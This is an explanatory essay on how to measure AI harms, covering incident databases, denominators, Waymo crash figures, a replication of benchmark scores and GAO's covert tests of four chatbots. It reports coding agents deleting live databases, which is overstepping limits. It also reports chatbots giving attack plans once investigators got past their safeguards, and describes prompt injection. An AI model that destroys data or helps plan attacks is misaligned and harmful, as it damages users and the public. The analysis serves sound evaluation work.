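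Children's own reports don't depend on company scanners or IWF's searches. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. IWF's figures also rose, though some of the images children reported may come from ordinary editing software, and reports may have increased because more children had heard of the reporting service.

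### Which developer figures these sources can test

Researchers can use NCMEC's register to check whether a developer filed the reports it claims. By combining the register with IWF's searches, they can also roughly judge whether AI-made abuse material is becoming more common, if they allow for changes in scanning and filing. IWF's figures for 2026 would be a good reason to doubt a developer's claim that such material was disappearing.

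Neither NCMEC's nor IWF's data can show how often people ask a particular model for abuse material, or how often it complies. NCMEC does not receive the cases a company missed, IWF's published counts do not identify the model behind each image, and neither organisation has the total number of requests. Amazon, for instance, writes that it is not aware of any case in which its models generated abuse material. That may well be true, but an absence of reports from Amazon would not show that there were none, because the company can report only the cases it knows about.

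## What incident databases can say about how often AI fails

Incident databases cover AI failures of every kind, from deepfake scams to driverless-car crashes, and their editors learn of most incidents from the news. NCMEC's register is narrower, covering only the sexual exploitation of children, and companies file most of its reports. The databases' yearly totals are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is becoming, though researchers and journalists sometimes quote them for that purpose. The individual entries can help to test narrower claims.

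### How incidents get into a database

The most quoted totals come from the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI. Under the database's rules, editors normally add a later article about the same event to the existing entry as another report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, more than four reports per incident.

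The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of editors. The OECD says the monitor scans 150,000 news sources. A service called Event Registry groups the articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI caused harm, and hazards, where it could have.

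The OECD's monitor, which uses software to select articles, lists far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the monitor, and 1,460 incidents for the database. But some of the monitor's incidents are not single events, because the software also lets through articles that describe a general pattern or combine several events.

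AIAAIC, a third register, also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It accepts incidents as well as controversies, such as one about the material Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

The newest of the four, *The Agent Incident Registry*, covers only AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting files or sending emails. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source up to September 2026, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needs a working link and a supporting word-for-word quotation, and they set aside 52 leads that had neither. A second person checked every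 record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people working independently would agree.

Kumar and colleagues also separate real harm from demonstrations, in which a researcher shows that an attack would work. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This percentage depends on who publishes. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the records, and without them the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40%. People also seldom publish cases in which a safeguard worked, so the percentage is not a failure rate.

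Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to estimate prevalence or rank vendors. Their employer sells security products for AI agents and could profit from alarming numbers, which makes this restraint more credible. A count of records would also be a poor measure of harm, because one record can cover a single deleted folder or a campaign with thousands of victims. Under these rules, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would count as one record, even though it involved hundreds of agents.

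The warning about rankings also applies to the general databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This may only be because many people use ChatGPT and journalists like to write about it. According to the study, databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The tools fraudsters use also often go unidentified. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

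### From 233 incidents to 362

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. That is a rise of 55%. Whether AI became more likely to cause harm each time someone used it depends on how much use grew:

change in rate = (362 / 233) / growth in use

If use doubled, the rate fell by 22% (1.55 / 2 = 0.78). If use grew by a quarter, the rate rose by 24% (1.55 / 1.25 = 1.24).

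| Growth in use, 2024 to 2025 | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|
| 25% | up 24% |
| 55% | none |
| 100% | down 22% |
| 200% | down 48% |

Even this assumes that the database captured the same share of harms in both years. Suppose use grew by a quarter, but journalists' growing interest in AI also raised the share of harms that reached the database from 10% to 12.5%. The count would then grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, enough to explain the whole rise even if the rate of harm stayed the same. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that greater media scrutiny accounts for part of the increase.

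*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) interprets the rise in incident counts as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and developers' ability to make systems safe. Such a gap may well exist, but these counts are no evidence of it, because rapid deployment of ever safer systems could produce the same rise. Stanford HAI adds that the OECD's monitor also shows a sharp increase, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both registers depend on news coverage and the Grok scandal occurred that month.

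The same AI Index also gives a rate, the share of organisations that reported an AI incident. In a survey of businesses run with the consultancy McKinsey, it was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that had any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents did not become more widespread, but they became more frequent in the organisations affected. The survey covers only incidents that managers noticed and were willing to admit, and it too leaves out how much each organisation used AI.

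Loose readings of incident data can spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline saying a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### The search for a denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents won't solve it, because they add to the count of harms without revealing how often AI is used.

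The right denominator for a failure rate is often unclear. Santoro suggests that a hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or every patient visit in which AI played any part. Suppose a hospital records ten harms in a year with one million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 visits. Its rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 1,000 visits. All three are correct, but a software company would prefer the first, and a patient might care most about the last.

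For other uses the unit is fairly obvious, but nobody publishes the number. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions AI influenced. Chatbot developers already know how many conversations their products handle, so they could supply a denominator, but nobody has one for deepfakes made with freely downloadable software.

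Abraham and colleagues tried to build substitutes. For deepfakes, they counted the stars, which work like bookmarks, that eight popular software projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every two years, on the theory that people stop using old tools. This method is ingenious but very rough. Someone using a starred program may make a single joke video or mass-produce fraudulent ones, and people who make deepfakes on a commercial website may never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues therefore present their results as patterns in reporting, not as rates of harm.

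They also tested the AI Incident Database on driverless cars, where California requires companies to report both their collisions and their mileage. If news-based counts were a good guide to the real number of failures, the database's counts should have risen and fallen with the official collision reports. The correlation was only 0.12, and no more than 0.20 after allowing for delays in reporting.

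The researchers then used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, called Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The comparison is flawed because the incidents seem to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human at the wheel, which California's reports on driverless cars would not cover. The paper also counts 85 months in a period that contains 74. A cleaner comparison might find a stronger link, but the database had at most four such incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions, so most of the collisions were clearly missing from the news.

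From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the number per million miles fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. A decline is plausible, but a change at least that large would appear by chance about 27% of the time. They conclude that panels of experts should judge whether a type of harm is rare, growing or established, using incident data as one input. This conclusion acknowledges the limits of the AI Incident Database's counts, and one co-author, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation behind the database.

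### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

When two lists each cover part of a population, statisticians can sometimes estimate its full size from the overlap. Ecologists use this method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. The formula is:

estimated total = first count × second count / overlap

Suppose one register has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first register contains 12 of the second's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200. The formula gives the same result, 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two registers together hold 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so 112 would be missing from both.

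If the first register contains 30% of the incidents in the second, we can infer that it contains 30% of all incidents only if being in one register doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. This condition fails when both registers rely on the same newspapers. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and journalists covered 100 of them. If one register records 60 of those 100 at random and the other records 40, they should share about 24. The estimated total is then 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 900.

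Editors also don't pick stories at random. If both registers favour the most famous cases, they might share 32 incidents, and the estimate would drop to 75, which is fewer than the number of incidents journalists covered. Poor matching raises the estimate. If researchers in the first example had missed six of the 12 shared incidents because the registers gave them different titles, the estimate would have doubled to 400.

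The existing registers are even less independent than this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to relabel 1,600 incidents, all taken from the AI Incident Database. For these two lists, the formula would give 1,600 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,600, which would imply that every incident had been recorded. Kumar and colleagues, who built their database by searching others, point out that duplicates in their sources cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

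A fairer test would compare a news-based database with one compiled from other sources, such as hospital records or insurance claims. The two would have to cover the same kinds of event, and both would still miss harms that the victims never noticed.

### Expert rankings and the incident record

Researchers can also use incidents to test opinions about which failures matter most. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on language models. The ranking relies heavily on a vote, in which about 29 practitioners scored the candidates for 2026. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the vote with 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had a usable label. They used three language models to sort the incidents into 20 types of risk, then corrected the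 counts for estimated labelling errors.

The experts' vote and the incident data agreed only weakly (kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), and the agreement may be no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will follow them. Misinformation came second in the data and thirteenth in the vote.

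This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Companies work hard to block prompt injection, so a dangerous attack could leave few successful cases behind. New threats also have little history. Many of the "incidents" may have harmed no one, because 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled entries came from databases of software flaws, which somebody may have found and fixed before anyone exploited them. In the Agent Incident Registry, only two of 199 flaws disclosed in this way involved real harm.

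The labels are another weakness. Only 13% of the incidents the models assigned to one type of risk belonged there. A single author labelled the 1,200 incidents used as the answer key, and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. Misinformation ranks high largely because of entries from AIAAIC, and nobody measured how often the labels on those entries were right.

Lambros and Wilson, who help to lead the OWASP project, nonetheless call the expert ranking robust. Their reason is that four AI models, including the three that had sorted the incidents, scored below the study's baseline for accuracy when they relabelled a test set. But relabelling incidents could have changed only the incident ranking, not the experts' votes. Their more modest conclusion, that incidents deserve some weight in such a list but not enough to overturn the vote, is better supported. They gave the incidents a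 quarter of the weight.

### Checking the reports and re-enacting them

An incident count also depends on the reports being true. In the ROGUE-AI project, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*) traced 253 incidents involving AI agents to the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted two, and seven remained unconfirmed.

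In one of the contradicted cases, a Swedish broadcaster concluded that human error had caused the deletion of a finished season of a television show, which a headline had attributed to an AI agent. Such cases make up under 1% of the records, so removing them would hardly change a yearly total. Correcting the records matters more, because 30% had a wrong detail that could mislead anyone comparing models or tracking incidents by month. AI agents did most of this checking, and a person decided only when the agents could not confirm a source.

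Wang and colleagues then re-enacted some of the incidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. According to the incident report, this happened because development work and the live site shared that database. The researchers built an offline copy of this set-up and a second copy that was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is much stronger evidence for the report's explanation than another news article would be.

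Across 108 re-enactments, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the supposed cause. The paper's headline figure, that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the re-enactments, is less impressive than it seems, because in 39 of the 96 successes the harm appeared only after the researchers tried older or weaker models or revised the set-up, though they limited the revisions to what the original reports supported.

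The 18% to 33% rates have a known denominator, but they apply only when the hazard is present. If one agent session in 10,000 involved a comparable hazard, and agents caused harm in a quarter of those, the overall rate would be 1 in 40,000. Developers could use their own logs to estimate what share of sessions involve such a hazard, but outsiders have no good way to do so.

The incidents are also relevant to OWASP's ranking. Of 72 cases that caused harm outside tests, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection, while 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated were prompt injections. Ordinary mistakes may therefore deserve more attention than security experts give them. But news reports probably exaggerate how much more common mistakes are than attacks, because customers notice a missing database at once, while successful attackers try to leave no trace.

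### Driverless cars, where rates can be checked

Driverless cars are the clearest exception to the denominator problem. In California, companies that test them must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Federal rules also require crash reports. Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, and people whose cars are damaged have good reason to file an insurance claim, even if the developer would prefer they didn't.

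Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, claims that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its reported crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles with published crash rates for human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano's team later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

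This is still a developer's figure, because Waymo's staff chose the methods. Their main judgment was how to correct the human benchmark for minor crashes that people don't report. If the corrected human rate were twice the true rate, Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes would be 90% of the true human rate rather than 45%, and most of its advantage would disappear. Its rate of injury crashes would be 40% of the human rate rather than 20%, still a large improvement, so an error in the benchmark would explain much less of the injury result.

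Insurance claims give a second measure that relies less on crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are new, which might explain some of the gap, so the researchers also compared them with recent human-driven cars with modern safety features. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

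The claims study isn't fully independent either. Waymo carried it out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and its predecessor shares two authors, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, with Kusano's 56.7-million-mile study. Liability claims also depend on who was at fault, so a car that other drivers often hit from behind could have few claims and many crashes. But the crash and claims data err in different ways and still support the same conclusion. No chatbot developer can offer a comparable check on its misuse figures. The mileage is probably the weakest part of the evidence, because outsiders mostly rely on Waymo's own count. The company reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Overstated mileage would lower both the crash rate and the claim rate, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

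Tesla's figures are more contentious. For years the company has compared how far its cars travel between crashes while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, with an average for all US driving. Critics object that people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, and that the national average includes much older cars. The two figures have also covered different crashes, since Tesla has mainly counted those severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device.

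Driving software can seem to prevent many crashes just because of the roads it is used on. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in towns, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 2.5. If people used the software only on motorways and it made no difference to safety, they would still have one crash per million miles there. Compared with the overall human average, the software would seem to prevent 60% of crashes.

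A Tesla driver using Autopilot must supervise it and take over when it errs, so the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. Abraham and colleagues left Teslas out of part of their analysis for this reason. To test Tesla's claim, researchers would need data on crashes and miles driven for similar drivers in similar cars on the same kinds of road, with the software on and off.

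## Covert tests, expert panels and repeated benchmarks

Researchers would need crash and mileage records to check Tesla's safety claims, and they cannot create those records themselves. Chatbot safeguards are easier to check because anyone can open an account and try to get past them. Testers choose the questions and see every answer, but they learn little about how often other people misuse the product.

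### Epoch AI's repeat of a science exam

When a developer uses a public test, outsiders can run it again. GPQA is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry that is difficult even for people with doctorates. Developers often quote a score on its Diamond set of 198 questions when they release a model. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the exam itself to see whether developers inflate these scores. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the published score with its own. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

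| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
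| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error, which measures how far chance might move a score. For GPT-5, this gives (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as a significant difference, but the results furthest from zero were 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large.

Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure, which Mistral had endorsed. That figure doesn't belong in a test of self-reporting. Of the seven remaining scores, all self-reported, six were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give at least six heads about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that developers round in their own favour.

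The method would also miss moderate exaggeration. Anthropic could have published a score for Claude Opus 4.1 six points above Epoch's without the difference being statistically significant. The standard errors also seem too large for this comparison. They are about the size expected from chance in the selection of the exam's 198 questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of that chance variation should cancel out. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. That seems right for large exaggerations, at least on this exam and for each developer's best model.

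This result is weak evidence that developers report their safety scores honestly, because inflated GPQA scores are easier to catch. GPQA's questions are public, each has one correct answer, and anyone can buy access to most of the models, so outsiders would soon question a developer that added ten points to its score. A developer that writes its own safeguard test can keep the prompts and marking rules private, which makes a false score harder to detect.

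Two matching scores can also share an error. If GPQA's questions had leaked into a model's training data, the developer and Epoch would both have gotten inflated scores. Similarly, a developer could train a model on conversations that closely resemble its own safety test, and an outsider who repeated the test would confirm a score that overstates how safely the model behaves elsewhere.

### Four covert tests

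Senator Maggie Hassan asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO wrote its own test, and in spring 2026 its investigators tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. The results became public on 18 November in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

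The investigators used two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, for four tests in total. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which was which. Readers therefore can't rank the companies or tell how a platform would have handled the other scenario.

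*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. GAO had decided in advance to stop a test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a non-profit research organisation and academic studies. All four platforms resisted these prompts, so a test that used only them would have found no failures. The investigators then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common but did not publish.

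Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). All four plans suggested a method and specific targets. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, while one grid plan gave only a season and the other gave no timing.

GAO then had to judge whether the plans were "viable", by which it meant that a person could probably carry them out, not that the attack would succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO consulted the bomb squad commander of a big-city fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. Investigators visited suggested locations and looked into whether buying the materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They did not build anything, and GAO acknowledges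 that it could not verify every step.

The plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one put roads in the wrong place and another ignored high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged the plans viable, which is reasonable, since an attacker could find such errors by visiting the site, as the investigators did. However, experts' opinion that a plan is workable is weaker evidence than a measured result. Judges who knew that a chatbot had written the plan for a government inquiry might have been more likely to see it as dangerous. Giving the experts a mix of AI-written, human-written and deliberately useless plans, without saying which was which, would have shown how well they could tell them apart.

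GAO also found that the information was not new, and that the platforms' main benefit was to save time by combining it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but all four tests used AI. To measure the saving, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators attempting the same task with a search engine.

### Whether the safeguards failed

GAO wrote that its prompts triggered the safeguards on every platform and that it then circumvented them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, was blunter with reporters. He said the safeguards "failed" in GAO's single test of each company, according to *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) summarizes the result more exactly,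 saying the guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing detailed plans.

Whether it is fair to say the safeguards "failed" depends on their purpose. They recognised dangerous requests, and the platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but all four times a determined person could still get a usable plan. Preventing that is surely what matters to the public when the risk is a bombing. Still, a safeguard that delays an attacker by several hours is worth having, since some people will give up and the developer has more time to notice.

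The companies did not seriously contest the results. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO gave its findings to companies that asked for them, so Anthropic may have been unable to verify them because it lacked full transcripts. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests.

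OpenAI's reply was the most informative because it gave figures. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a safeguard score of 99.1%, apparently for the same test in which GAO got a viable attack plan.

Both results can be correct because OpenAI graded single responses and GAO judged what a whole conversation had produced. An attacker doesn't need every answer, and a few bad ones may be enough. Suppose each response has an independent chance of 3 in 325 of falling short. The chance of getting at least one such response in n attempts is:

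1 − (1 − 3/325)ⁿ

A person who keeps trying will probably get past a safeguard that works 99% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 50% after 75 attempts and 95% after 325. The real odds may be worse for the developer, because people learn from each refusal.

Another possible explanation is that some of the plan came from responses that OpenAI considers acceptable individually, such as facts about a building or a public event. In that case, stricter grading of single responses would not have caught the problem, and OpenAI would need a safeguard that applies to the whole conversation.

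### How much a few tests can prove

A single test that gets a chatbot to give out some kind of information disproves a claim that it never does. Few developers make that claim, and Anthropic concedes the point in its reply to GAO. It is harder to infer from a small number of tests how often a chatbot gives out such information.

Suppose a red-team panel, a group of testers who deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully, runs 100 independent tests of a chatbot and never succeeds. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the chatbot fails in a share p of tests, the chance of 100 clean results in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

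(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The panel can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit when no test fails. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 tests, a panel would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At one working day per test, as GAO's method might require, that would take 100 people more than a year.

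The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If a tester rewords one request 100 times, the chatbot may refuse all 100 for the same reason, so the panel has learned about only one request. A second tester with a different idea could still succeed on the first try.

The same reasoning applies to GAO's four successes. One success in one test is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so GAO has very little evidence about any single platform. The Stochastic Parrot notes that GAO did not consider its sample statistically significant. But the four successes together are informative about the platforms as a group. If investigators like these succeeded less than 47% of the time on average, they would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A reader can fairly conclude that in spring 2026 a skilled and patient tester had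 a good chance of getting such a plan from a leading chatbot, but not which chatbot was weakest.

Running more tests on each chatbot makes it possible to rank them. CCDH, the campaign group that counted Grok's images, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%.

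Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but too few to distinguish chatbots with similar scores. At a rate near 50%, the margin of error for 18 independent tests is about 23 percentage points either way. If CCDH's percentages are exact, it collected more than one response in some or all scenarios. But responses to similar requests within one scenario tend to be alike, so each extra response adds less information than an independent test would.

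Claude did comparatively well in CCDH's test, yet GAO got an attack plan from it a few months later. The findings are compatible because CCDH mostly measured whether a chatbot helps someone who asks, whereas GAO measured whether it keeps refusing someone who persists. A developer could improve its result on the first kind of test without much improving its result on the second. CCDH also counted a school campus map as help when the user had shown an interest in school violence, and a map alone is much less than a viable plan.

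### A tester's success rate is not the rate of misuse

GAO succeeded in 100% of its tests, but nobody would infer that 100% of users plan attacks. The less obvious mistake is to treat a high success rate as a sign that misuse must be common. Successful misuse depends on two quantities:

share of users who succeed = share who try × share of those who succeed

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million, or 100 people, tries to use it to plan an attack. If all of them were as persistent as GAO's investigators, nearly all might get a plan. If most gave up at the first refusal and only a tenth succeeded, ten people would get one. An expert panel can help to estimate the share who succeed, provided that its testers resemble the people who try, but it can't show how many people try.

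Authorities say gunmen used AI to plan shootings in Florida and Canada, ABC News reports. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. Like bans, referrals count only the people a company noticed and chose to report. A single successful mass-casualty attack could kill many people, so GAO's result matters for policy even if hardly anyone ever attempts one.

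Covert tests can help fill this gap by showing how many cases a company misses. GAO knew that all four of its accounts had asked for attack plans. After the tests, one company suspended the account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, but GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. So between one and three of the four companies reacted. Four accounts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a few hundred similar accounts would give a good estimate of the sensitivity that OpenAI leaves out of its figures on users in distress.

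The same approach works for alerts. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for teenagers, and Chakarian reported that suicide alerts meant for parents had failed to reach them. Scoring the chatbot's replies for safety would not reveal this fault, because ChatGPT could answer a suicidal teenager well even if the parents never received an alert. An alert can fail because the software misses the message, someone decides the danger isn't serious, or the notification never arrives. An outside test shows what the family experiences, but not which of these problems caused the failure.

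If alerts fail in a test, that disproves a promise that parents will always hear of a crisis. It doesn't show how often parents aren't alerted in real crises, because testers may write differently from distressed teenagers. An evaluation of the whole system would also have to count false alarms. A product that alerted parents to every sad message would pass a test for missed crises but still be useless, and some teenagers would stop confiding in it.

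### Who tests, and which version

Seven months passed between GAO's tests and the public release of its report, so Google's objection that the models had changed is fair. But it would apply to almost any careful study, because developers now update their products faster than investigators can write up results. CCDH's finding that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies about self-harm than GPT-4o had the same problem. A change of model also doesn't prove that the weakness is gone. Checking that requires running the old test on the new version, which only GAO or the companies could do properly because GAO redacted the model details and results.

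The skill of the testers is harder to hold constant. GAO's investigators posed as novices, but posing doesn't remove a tester's experience, and they started with professional test prompts. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A panel could address this by recruiting both novices and specialists and reporting what share of each group had succeeded after one, five and twelve hours. The developer could reasonably say that its safeguard stops most people if specialists succeeded within an hour but novices almost never did, though not if both groups succeeded quickly.

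Many panels, including the clinicians who rated GPT-5's replies on mental health, work for the developer or depend on its cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute to find weaknesses in GPT-5's and ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI supplied its internal policy guidance, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models without guardrails. It also reports that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and a classifier.

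GAO used ordinary accounts and had no such access. Testers who have a model without guardrails can tell whether a refusal comes from the safeguard or from the model's inability to do the task. That model serves as a kind of control, as Chile did for Argentina's scraped prices. Testers can also find weaknesses much faster with it. But the developer chooses who gets this access, as Anthropic did in its pilot with usage data.

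Covert testing protects against this. The company can't select the testers or prepare for them, and it can't treat their accounts differently if it doesn't know which accounts are theirs. GAO needed only subscriptions for its tests, and some of those were free.

### Comparing a panel's result with a developer's score

OpenAI's 3 in 325 and GAO's one success in one test aren't yet comparable. They use different units, and OpenAI applied its current policy while GAO asked whether a person could carry out the plan. OpenAI also graded its own product's answers.

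In a fair comparison, the developer and independent experts would grade the same conversations, all from a named version of the product with its usual filters switched on. Suppose independent testers held 300 conversations, with topics and time limits agreed in advance. Experts who didn't know which company's chatbot they were reading would judge each response and each conversation as a whole, and the developer would do the same using its own rules. If the experts found a harmful result in 5% of conversations, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell a sound safeguard from a poor one.

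If the experts and the developer agreed on the single responses but the experts found many more harmful conversations, the likely problem would be that the developer grades single responses rather than whole conversations. If they disagreed on the single responses too, either the developer's policy would be more lenient than the experts' standard or its grading would be careless. The agreed topics would have to include ordinary requests from nurses, chemistry teachers and crime novelists, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get the best score.

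GAO could begin with existing material. If OpenAI's 325 responses came from the covert test, as seems likely, GAO could ask its bomb squad commander or its electricity expert, depending on the scenario, to grade them without seeing OpenAI's marks. OpenAI could in turn say whether it thinks the whole conversation revealed a viable plan.

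## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: the developer's account and outside records

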